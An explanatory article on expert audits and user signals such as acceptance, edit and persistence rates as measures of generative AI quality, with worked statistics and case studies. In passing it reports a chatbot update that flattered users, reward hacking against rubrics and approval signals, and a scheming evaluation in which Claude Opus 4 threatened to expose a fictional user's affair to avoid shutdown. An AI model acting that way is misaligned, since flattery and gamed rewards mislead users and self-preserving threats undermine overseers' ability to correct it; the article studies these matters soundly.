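# Expert audits and user acceptance rates as quality signals for generative AI

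## What are expert audits and user signals, and when is each collected?

Expert audits and user signals are the two main kinds of evidence developers use to judge the outputs of a generative AI model, which produces text, code or other content in response to a request, called a prompt. In an expert audit, people with relevant skills examine a sample of outputs, or the model in use, in a structured way. For example, physicians might grade medical answers, or programmers might review code. A user signal is anything users do or say that the developer records and interprets as a judgement of an output. Users give explicit feedback on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a vote between two answers. Developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as whether a user accepts a suggestion, rewrites it, rephrases the request or leaves.

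A retailer's support desk might use an AI assistant to draft replies to customers' emails. For each draft, a clerk sends it unchanged, edits it first, or deletes it and writes a new one. The system records each choice, so the retailer collects thousands of small judgements a day at almost no cost. But the clerk is in a hurry and may not know whether the draft gives the right refund deadline. A senior colleague could find out by checking drafts against the returns policy, but checking fifty would take her an afternoon, and the rest of that day's drafts would go out without her seeing them.

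### One model update, from training to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a useful public outline of when each kind of evidence is collected. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users. The software blogger Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, compared it to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

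An update starts from a pre-trained base model, which has learned from a very large body of writing how to continue text. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and adjust it to make similar responses more likely. Experts can contribute at this stage, before the model has produced anything for them to audit. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health and also rated the answers of different models.

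In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward signal, and in practice developers combine several. OpenAI says its signals are meant to measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them.

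The weighting between signals matters as much as the signals themselves. OpenAI's account gives no formula, but a simple weighted sum shows why. Suppose a customer of the retailer wants a refund after the deadline. One draft reply correctly declines and scores 1 for correctness but only 0.2 for approval from clerks, who expect an argument. Another promises the refund against policy and scores 0 for correctness and 1 for approval. With weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on approval, the correct draft scores 0.76 and the false promise 0.30. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the false promise scores higher, at 0.60 against 0.52. Training would then push the assistant toward promising refunds, even though the standard for correctness hasn't changed.

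OpenAI's teams test many such adjustments separately and then merge them into one candidate model, which goes through offline evaluations. The code-hosting company GitHub defines these as the tests it runs before changing anything in its production environment, the live product. OpenAI's evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. They are quick to repeat and easy to compare across versions, but a better score may not carry over to live use. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* explains that real inputs are often ambiguous, important context may be missing, and the test set may not resemble the mix of requests users send.

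OpenAI's internal testers, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well, also try each new model by hand in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". These are expert judgements but barely audits in the sense above, since they rely more on taste and free exploration than on a fixed sample or a rubric (a written list of grading criteria). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of expert assessment that are more structured: outside laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model, outside reviewers criticise the company's methods, and subject-matter experts try the model on tasks from their field and score it through surveys. Separately, red teams attack the model to test its safeguards.

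In May 2025, the OpenAI safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, while its tests for hallucination (invented facts) and deception were used more to track progress. The company said it would from then on treat behavioural faults, including faults of personality, as grounds for holding a model back.

User signals are normally first collected in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to two versions and compares their behaviour. Random assignment matters because if the retailer gave its new assistant to whichever clerks volunteered, a rise in accepted drafts might only mean that volunteers like new software. OpenAI runs the test on a small number of users and looks at thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

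Developers continue to monitor a model after the A/B test, once it is fully released. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Developers also adjust existing models. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time one model spends reasoning before it answers, after observing that users preferred faster responses. GPT-5.3 Instant received an update on 3 March 2026, which OpenAI said directly reflected user feedback, and another on 16 March. At that pace, reactions to one version are still arriving while the developer prepares the next.

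User data can also be used for further training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and by default does not train on business customers' data. If someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, which users may not expect.

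OpenAI has added to this outline since May 2025 but has not published a replacement. The largest addition is in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI's researchers take recent conversations, delete the old model's reply, have the new model write another, and check the new replies for faults. This lets them test the new model on users' own messages before it is released. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and people may ask a more capable model for different things than they asked the old one. OpenAI presents it as a complement to adversarial tests and red teams.

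Other additions concern danger more than everyday quality. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's tone or ordinary accuracy. Governments have also begun to affect the last steps. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reported that, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI would give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before the public. The wider launch followed in July 2026. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) described government concern over possible cybersecurity risks before that launch. The May 2025 sequence is still the outline for the ordinary quality of answers.

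### The main signals compared

The signals differ in how long the developer has to wait and in how much the person judging is in a position to know.

| Signal | Who judges | When | What the developer observes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | A specialist | Mostly before release, sometimes on samples of live use | A grade for one output, often against a rubric | Specialist's time; writing the rubric |
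| Expert comparison | A specialist | Mostly before release, often new model against old | Which of two outputs the specialist prefers | Specialist's time, with two outputs to read |
| Acceptance | A user | At the moment of use | The user takes the output or passes over it | Very little beyond logging |
| Edit | A user | Between accepting the text and sending or saving it | The difference between the model's text and the final text | Storing both versions, which may hold private material |
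| Persistence | The user, and anyone who later works on the text | Minutes to weeks after acceptance | How much of the accepted text survives | Tracking the text; waiting |
| Thumbs | A user | Just after the output | A click up or down, sometimes with a comment | Little for the developer; a moment's effort for the user |
| Vote | A user | When the product shows two answers | Which answer the user picks | A second answer to generate and to read |
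| Follow-up message | A user | The next turn of the conversation | Thanks, a complaint, a correction, the same question reworded | Interpreting free text, by hand or with another model |
| Return visit | A user | Days to months later | Whether the user comes back | A long wait, with no tie to any one output |

Thumbs and votes are explicit feedback, while acceptance, edits, persistence and return visits are implicit. Follow-up messages have features of both. A user who writes "That's wrong, the deadline is 30 days" is deliberately judging the answer, but to get a better one rather than to rate it. A reworded question is weaker evidence of a bad answer, since the user may only have noticed that the first wording was unclear.

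Developers often use several signals together. For GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, the company's *The road to better completions* reports both the acceptance rate (accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown) and the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. Using both measures distinguishes suggestions that programmers keep from those they accept but soon delete.

Return visits are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that the product is useful. It also says that less time in the product often means it worked. Both can be true, but minutes of use alone don't distinguish satisfied users from frustrated ones. People also return out of habit or because their employer pays for the subscription.

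Expert audits have more visible costs than user signals. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline on principle, and says that payment never depends on the result. The assessors also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications before they appear. These expenses and procedures are one reason audits cover samples, while user signals can cover nearly everything.

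### Where a signal and quality come apart

A proxy is something measured in place of the quality one cares about. The retailer wants replies that are true and that solve the customer's problem. It can't measure this directly, so it counts how many drafts the clerks send unchanged. OpenAI also calls its offline evaluations a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. Expert ratings are proxies too, because the senior colleague sees the draft and the returns policy but not whether the customer understood the reply.

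A good proxy is both reliable and valid, which are separate properties. A measure is reliable if two reviewers, or one reviewer on two occasions, give the same draft the same verdict. Developers often check this through inter-rater agreement, which OpenAI defines as how often experts reach the same conclusion about whether a response is desirable. A measure is valid if it tracks quality. Suppose the retailer's rubric covers only grammar and politeness. Two reviewers might agree on 95 of 100 drafts, which would make their grades reliable. But the grades would be nearly useless for judging quality, because both reviewers would pass a polite email with the wrong refund deadline.

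Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, but if their verdicts are nearly random, no single verdict can track quality. Classical test theory, the statistics behind exam scoring, quantifies this limit. Under its standard assumptions, if two independent gradings of the same drafts correlate at *r*, neither can correlate with true quality at more than the square root of *r*. Gradings that correlate at 0.49 therefore have a validity of at most 0.7. Averaging over more reviewers raises the limit because their random errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove errors they all share, such as those caused by a rubric that leaves out factual accuracy.

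Selection bias arises when the cases a developer measures differ systematically from the cases it wants to know about. Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are bad. Annoyed clerks give a thumbs-down to 30 of the bad drafts, but satisfied clerks give a thumbs-up to only 10 of the 900 good ones. The dashboard then shows that 75 per cent of ratings are negative (30 out of 40), although only 10 per cent of the drafts are bad. Acceptance records can instead make the assistant look better than it is. If clerks answer the hardest emails themselves without opening the assistant, the records cover mostly easy cases.

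Audit samples can be unrepresentative too. OpenAI deliberately picks difficult conversations for its mental health tests, because easy ones would leave no room to measure improvement. This is sound as long as nobody reads the error rates as a forecast, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent average traffic. Replaying a broad sample of recent conversations reduces the bias, though OpenAI's sample of ChatGPT traffic still excludes users who do not let the company use their data to improve its models. An A/B test addresses a narrower part of the problem by making the two groups of clerks comparable. If clerks in both groups keep the hard emails to themselves, neither version is tested on those emails.

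Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is the principle that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down when authorities use it for control. At the retailer, acceptance may have tracked quality reasonably well at first, because clerks tended to reject bad drafts. The firm then makes acceptance the reward signal and retrains the assistant. Accurate drafts raise acceptance, but so do short, vague, friendly drafts in which a hurried clerk finds nothing to object to. Reinforcement learning favours any draft that gets accepted, so acceptance rises while customers write back with the same question.

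Developers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This can happen with expert ratings too, because an assistant can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric just as it can learn to suit a clerk's habits. Acceptance rates can also be distorted when no model is learning from them. If the manager sets every clerk a target of 80 per cent acceptance, some clerks will click "accept" on a draft and then rewrite all of it.

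## How is an expert audit run, and how reliable are its verdicts?

To run an expert audit, a developer chooses reviewers, samples outputs, hides who or what produced them, has the reviewers grade them in a fixed format, deals with disagreements and reports how uncertain the result is. A weakness in any step can change the verdict, sometimes by more than the difference between two models.

### From choosing the experts to reporting a result

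The reviewers must know enough to notice the faults that matter. Medical advice needs a physician, AI-written code often goes to the project's maintainers, and the retailer needs someone who knows its returns policy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose experts to write the tasks for its test of professional work. They had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI took fewer than one applicant in ten. It then recruited additional experts from the same occupations to grade the work.

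Next the developer decides what the reviewers will see. Reviewing hard cases finds more faults per hour of expert time, but only a random sample of live requests gives a failure rate for ordinary use. Developers can combine the two by sampling risky groups more heavily and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of traffic. Suppose refund emails make up a tenth of the retailer's traffic, and the senior colleague finds 10 faulty drafts among 50 refund emails and one among 50 other emails. The raw failure rate is 11 per cent, but the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8 per cent.

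Similar cases also add less information than the same number of varied ones. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, simulated small audits by resampling a large set of translation ratings. With a budget of 900 ratings, their scores for the translation systems were more accurate when they sampled only three consecutive sentences per document and so covered more documents.

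Blinding means hiding the origin of each output, so that a reviewer's opinion of a company or of AI in general cannot affect the grade. Freitag and colleagues hid the names of the translation systems and presented the systems to each rater in a different random order. Complete blinding is hard because an output's style and content can reveal its source. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The researchers removed model names from the files but kept the style and content, since editing them would have changed the work the experts were judging.

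Reviewers should grade separately before they compare notes, because otherwise a junior reviewer may follow a senior one. The developer can then average the scores, take a majority vote or ask another expert to decide. If three reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right about 90 per cent of the time, but neither voting nor averaging can remove a mistake that all three share.

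The report should give a margin of error with the result. For a failure rate *p* in *n* independent cases, an approximate 95 per cent interval is *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The retailer's 10 faulty refund drafts out of 50 give an estimate of 20 per cent, with an interval from about 9 to 31 per cent. The interval covers only chance variation in the sample, not a biased choice of cases or mistakes by the reviewers.

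### Agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers can agree often simply because most outputs are good. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Let *p*ₒ be the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Then

kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

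Suppose two of the retailer's reviewers grade the same 100 drafts, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They both pass 84, both fail 4, and disagree on the other 12. Observed agreement is 88 per cent, but two people who each passed 90 per cent of drafts at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. Of the 16 drafts that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 4.

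If each reviewer had instead failed half the drafts, the same 88 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.76. Kappa therefore depends on both the reviewers' consistency and how common faults are in the sample. Two audits with different mixes of easy and hard cases can't be compared by kappa alone.

### Rubric grading

In rubric grading, a reviewer or an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs) checks each answer against written criteria. For a patient who describes crushing chest pain, a rubric might give an answer 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 4 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language, and subtract 6 for inventing a drug dose. The maximum is 16. An answer that recommends an ambulance in plain language but invents a dose scores 6, the same as one that asks about symptoms in plain language but never mentions an ambulance. Adding up points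 lets minor strengths offset a dangerous omission, so the developer needs to check the critical criteria separately as well as the total.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this format on a large scale. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It contains 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, covering seven themes and five aspects of an answer. A subset of 1,000 harder conversations helps show where models still fail.

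The survey reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year. But worst-case performance was a third lower, and the models were still unreliable in emergencies and at seeking missing context. One way to measure a worst case is to have the model answer the same question several times and keep the lowest score. This suits medicine because a patient receives only one answer and isn't helped by better ones the model might have given.

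Experts can disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, which kappa can measure one criterion at a time. They can also disagree about which criteria belong in the rubric and how many points each deserves. Two graders can apply a rubric identically even if half of their colleagues would have written a different one. Disagreement about the rubric's content matters more when developers also use the rubric as a training reward, because the model then learns the rubric's priorities.

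### Blind comparison with human work

GDPval asks professionals which of two pieces of work is better, rather than using fixed criteria. The public part of the test has 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and the deliverables include spreadsheets, slide decks, legal documents and videos. For each task, graders from the same occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, which they ranked. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times and had three graders assess each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 per model. Graders took 109 minutes on average to review a deliverable the first time they saw a task.

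Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons with the human professional's work. The margin of error is somewhere between about 2 and nearly 7 percentage points either way. The lower figure treats all 1,980 comparisons as independent, which they are not, because the nine comparisons on each task share the same request and human deliverable. The higher figure counts only the 220 tasks as independent.

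The researchers scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. The experts agreed 70.8 per cent of the time. Graders choosing at random, equally likely to pick each verdict, would reach about 56 per cent. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, on the ground that it fits ordered scores like these less directly. A similar correction for chance, using the 56 per cent benchmark, would give about 0.34. The experts' verdicts are informative, but one grader's verdict on one deliverable is weak evidence.

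A second round of grading supports this reading. Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's and asked other experts how bad they were. In about 23 per cent of these ratings, the new expert judged the model's work to be better than the human's. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 per cent were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic (for example, a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud). A win rate doesn't show how serious a failure is, since a slightly dull report and a dangerous one each count as one loss.

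Presentation also affects the verdicts. When the researchers prompted GPT-5 to check its files for formatting faults and avoid wordiness, its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points. This is partly a real improvement, since a client may well care about clean slides, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning about law or accounting. GDPval's requests are also unusually complete. Graders rated 89 per cent of them as well specified, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their original length and left the model to find the missing context.

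Scores have risen considerably since. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, lists win-or-tie rates of 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 for GPT-5.4, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rise from 47.6 per cent is far too large to come from sampling error, but the 1.9-point gap between OpenAI's two models could easily be chance if the test still used 220 tasks. OpenAI also designed the test, published the scores and sells the top-scoring model.

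Because expert grading is slow, researchers have tried to automate it. Patwardhan and colleagues built an LLM judge that agreed with human experts 65.7 per cent of the time, about 5 points below the experts' agreement with one another. It did worse on the outputs of OpenAI's more capable models. The judge was based on GPT-5, and the researchers cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used an LLM judge throughout its main analysis of GDPval tasks and checked it against two others. Pairs of judges gave exactly the same verdict 72.3 to 77.2 per cent of the time. But the judges could all be choosing the same polished but mistaken work, and only a comparison with professionals' verdicts can rule that out.

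### Clinician review of sensitive conversations

For conversations about suicide, psychosis or emotional dependence, auditors have no human deliverable to compare with the model's reply, and the best reply depends heavily on context. For its October 2025 review, OpenAI therefore had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether more than 1,800 responses were desirable or undesirable. They compared the new GPT-5 model with earlier ones, including GPT-4o.

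| Type of conversation | Number (*n*) reported | Fall in undesired responses against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% |

These are relative reductions, so they don't show how many bad responses remained. A 39 per cent fall could take the rate from 50 per cent to about 30, or from 10 to about 6. OpenAI did not publish the clinicians' underlying rates or say whether they knew which model had written each response. It drew the graders from the same network of clinicians that wrote ideal answers and gave high-level guidance. That makes their standards well informed, but the audit is less independent than one by people who had no part in designing the desired behaviour.

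The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. How far this exceeds chance depends on how often they marked responses as undesirable. If each clinician marked half the responses as undesirable, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and kappa would lie between 0.42 and 0.54, which would suggest moderate agreement. If each marked only a fifth as undesirable, chance agreement would be 68 per cent and kappa would lie between about 0.09 and 0.28, which would suggest very little agreement beyond chance.

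Some of this disagreement probably reflects differences of professional opinion. Clinicians may differ on whether a chatbot should challenge a delusion at once or calm the person first. Sending such a case to a third clinician produces a final label but doesn't settle which approach is better. A developer can learn more by recording each side's reasons and checking whether its written guidance covers the case.

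OpenAI's automated evaluations showed much larger improvements than the clinicians found. On difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, they scored the new model as 92 per cent compliant with OpenAI's guidance, against 27 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the automated score measures compliance with OpenAI's written definitions, so it can miss problems that a clinician might object to.

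### Marking errors one by one

Translation researchers have used a more detailed format, in which the reviewer marks each error and labels its type and severity. Freitag and colleagues adapted an existing scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM. A major error, such as a mistranslation that changes the meaning, adds 5 points to the score. A minor error adds 1, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. A segment (usually a sentence) too garbled to analyse adds 25. A sentence with one major mistranslation, one awkward phrase and one misplaced comma would score 6.1, where lower is better. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems.

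The researchers used news text from a 2020 machine translation competition, with 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. For each language pair they compared ten sets of translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors, three to a segment, and the researchers rotated the work through all 20 possible groups of three. Each translator assigned to a document rated all ten versions of it, so a translator's strictness affected every system alike.

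To test whether expertise mattered, the researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate the same material on a simple scale from 0 to 6. For the ten English-to-German versions, the crowd's averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese to English, professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked them second and seventh. Professionals ranked a deliberately paraphrased human translation into German above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth. The researchers attribute this to crowd workers preferring literal translations, which are easier to check.

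Each segment had three professional ratings but only one crowd rating, so the two groups were not matched exactly. Extra ratings reduce random noise, but the lack of them does not easily explain why the crowd gave nearly every system the same high score.

Error marking showed the gap between human and machine translation most clearly. The two ordinary human translations into German averaged 0.75 and 0.91 error points per segment, while the best machine translation averaged 2.02. Error marking also improved agreement. After the researchers sorted the error scores into seven bands, average agreement between pairs of translators was 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, where 1 is full agreement. On the simple scale, the professionals reached only 0.30 and 0.17. These numbers can't be compared with the clinicians' 71 to 77 per cent, because seven bands allow many more ways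 to disagree than two verdicts.

The translators still disagreed considerably. The strictest Chinese-to-English translator gave about 1.8 times as many error points as the most lenient. In an earlier study of detailed error marking, Lommel, Burchardt and Popovic found that annotators disagreed about exactly which words contained an error and how to categorize it. They suggest that the same disagreements exist in simpler formats, where a single overall score makes them invisible.

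The machine translation systems are now six years old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the finding about raters may matter more as models improve. Almost anyone can spot the worst translations when quality is poor, but inexperienced raters' noise and bias easily hide small differences between good translations. Freitag and colleagues calculated that to reproduce the full study's ranking closely (an expected rank correlation of at least 0.9), an audit would need 951 ratings per system for English into German and 3,720 for Chinese into English.

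### Open-ended interactive testing

In open-ended testing, experts explore a model's behaviour without a fixed set of prompts. A tester tries a request, reads the response, changes the approach and tries again. Testers usually produce a set of transcripts and an account of what triggered each failure. They can find problems this way that nobody thought to put in a rubric.

This kind of testing is poor at measuring how common those problems are. If a tester gets a dangerous answer on the four-hundredth attempt, that does not mean the failure rate is 1 in 400, because each attempt drew on the ones before and ordinary users do not search that way. A tester who finds nothing may have lacked time or imagination. Agreement between testers is also hard to measure because they rarely follow the same path, though two reviewers can grade the same transcripts.

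Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute over evidence of this kind. Scheming evaluations test whether a model will secretly act against its developers' wishes. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute criticised many of them for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and drawing exaggerated conclusions. In one well-known example, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which showed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. The researchers had repeatedly altered the scenario to close off the model's other options.

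Aengus Lynch, who led that study, said the team had set out to build a shocking demonstration so that people would understand the risk. Such a demonstration shows that the behaviour is possible. Researchers need a control condition, such as the same emails without the planned shutdown, to learn what causes it. To learn how often it happens, they need to keep the scenario the same, run it many times and report every run.

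Even a carefully controlled result may not carry over to other settings. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very hard to ensure that evaluators can learn much from their results beyond the specific settings they tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, adds that results vary more when evaluators test a system of several interacting agents instead of one model.

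### Why small audits miss rare failures

An audit that finds no failures can still leave room for many. Suppose a model fails independently in a fraction *p* of cases. The probability that *n* random cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

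If the retailer's expert checks 300 random drafts and finds no fault, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that writes 2,000 drafts a day would send out about 20 faulty ones daily. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the expert would have to check about 30,000 drafts and find no fault. At the earlier example's pace of fifty drafts an afternoon, that would take 600 afternoons.

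The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every failure. If they notice only 70 per cent of failures, the true failure rate could be about 1.4 per cent even when they find none in 300 drafts.

Rare situations are especially hard to audit because a random sample may hardly include them. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 30,000 messages would contain about three, far too few to judge how well the model handles them. OpenAI therefore has to search for such conversations or write difficult ones. If the detector used in a search wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary messages, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. Experts can then estimate how often the model fails in the conversations they reviewed, but estimating failures across all traffic also requires a good estimate of how common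 such conversations are.

### Who pays and selects the auditors

The developer usually chooses the auditors, decides what they can see and often pays them. An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if payment doesn't depend on the result. The developer can also influence the outcome by choosing a narrow question or withholding the data needed to answer a broader one.

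Readers outside the company can better judge an audit's verdict when the auditor explains what it saw. For example, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, reviewed part of an Anthropic report on risk. Anthropic had shown METR a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the report's public version, and had answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on evidence the public cannot see.

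In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators much closer access. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. These evaluators mainly study dangerous behaviour and the companies' safeguards, so they are unlikely to find a wrong refund deadline or a clumsy translation. But audits of everyday output quality also raise questions about payment, access and publication.

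Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two firms already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not yet settled, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

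On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or privileged legal communications, and do not normally see the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it considers the redactions excessive. The arrangement is the highest of three levels, and METR is the only evaluator at that level so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

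Anthropic's stated criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's arrangement appears closer to that standard than a contract with an existing business partner, though it still exists because Anthropic chose to offer it.

OpenAI moved more slowly. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with assessors. An agreement that gives evaluators the right to interview employees is less useful if employees are afraid to talk to them.

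On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work covertly against the company. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

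In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

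## What do acceptance, edit and persistence rates measure?

Acceptance, edit and persistence rates measure whether users take a model's output, how much they change it and how much of it they keep. Each rate is one count divided by another, so it depends on what the developer decides to count as well as on what users do.

### From opportunity to persistence

A code completion assistant shows a suggestion in grey text after the cursor, and the programmer can press a key to accept it. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, tracked GitHub Copilot's suggestions through several stages. An opportunity is a moment when a suggestion might fit according to the software's rules, for example because the cursor isn't in the middle of a word. Copilot shows a suggestion at only some of these moments, and the programmer then accepts it or keeps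 typing.

After a user accepts a suggestion, Copilot checks the text at 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds. It counts the suggestion as unchanged if the text is identical, and as mostly unchanged if the Levenshtein distance is below 33 per cent. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, expressed here as a share of length.

Suppose an assistant finds 2,000 opportunities in 50 hours of programming and shows 1,000 suggestions. The programmers accept 300, totaling 15,000 characters. Within ten minutes of each acceptance, they lightly edit 60 of these suggestions, delete another 60, and leave 180 unchanged. The table gives the resulting rates, alongside averages for the roughly 2,000 Copilot users whom Ziegler and colleagues studied over about four weeks.

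| Measure | Formula | Invented log | Average Copilot user, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown rate | Shown ÷ opportunities | 50% | 15% |
| Acceptance rate | Accepted ÷ shown | 30% | 26% |
| Persistence rate, 10 minutes | Unchanged ÷ accepted | 60% | 46% |
| Fuzzy persistence rate, 10 minutes | (Unchanged + lightly edited) ÷ accepted | 80% | 76% |
| Acceptances per opportunity | Accepted ÷ opportunities | 15% | 4% |
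| Unchanged per opportunity | Unchanged ÷ opportunities | 9% | 2% |
| Acceptance frequency | Accepted ÷ active hours | 6 per hour | 6.2 per hour |
| Contribution speed | Accepted characters ÷ active hours | 300 per hour | 335 per hour |

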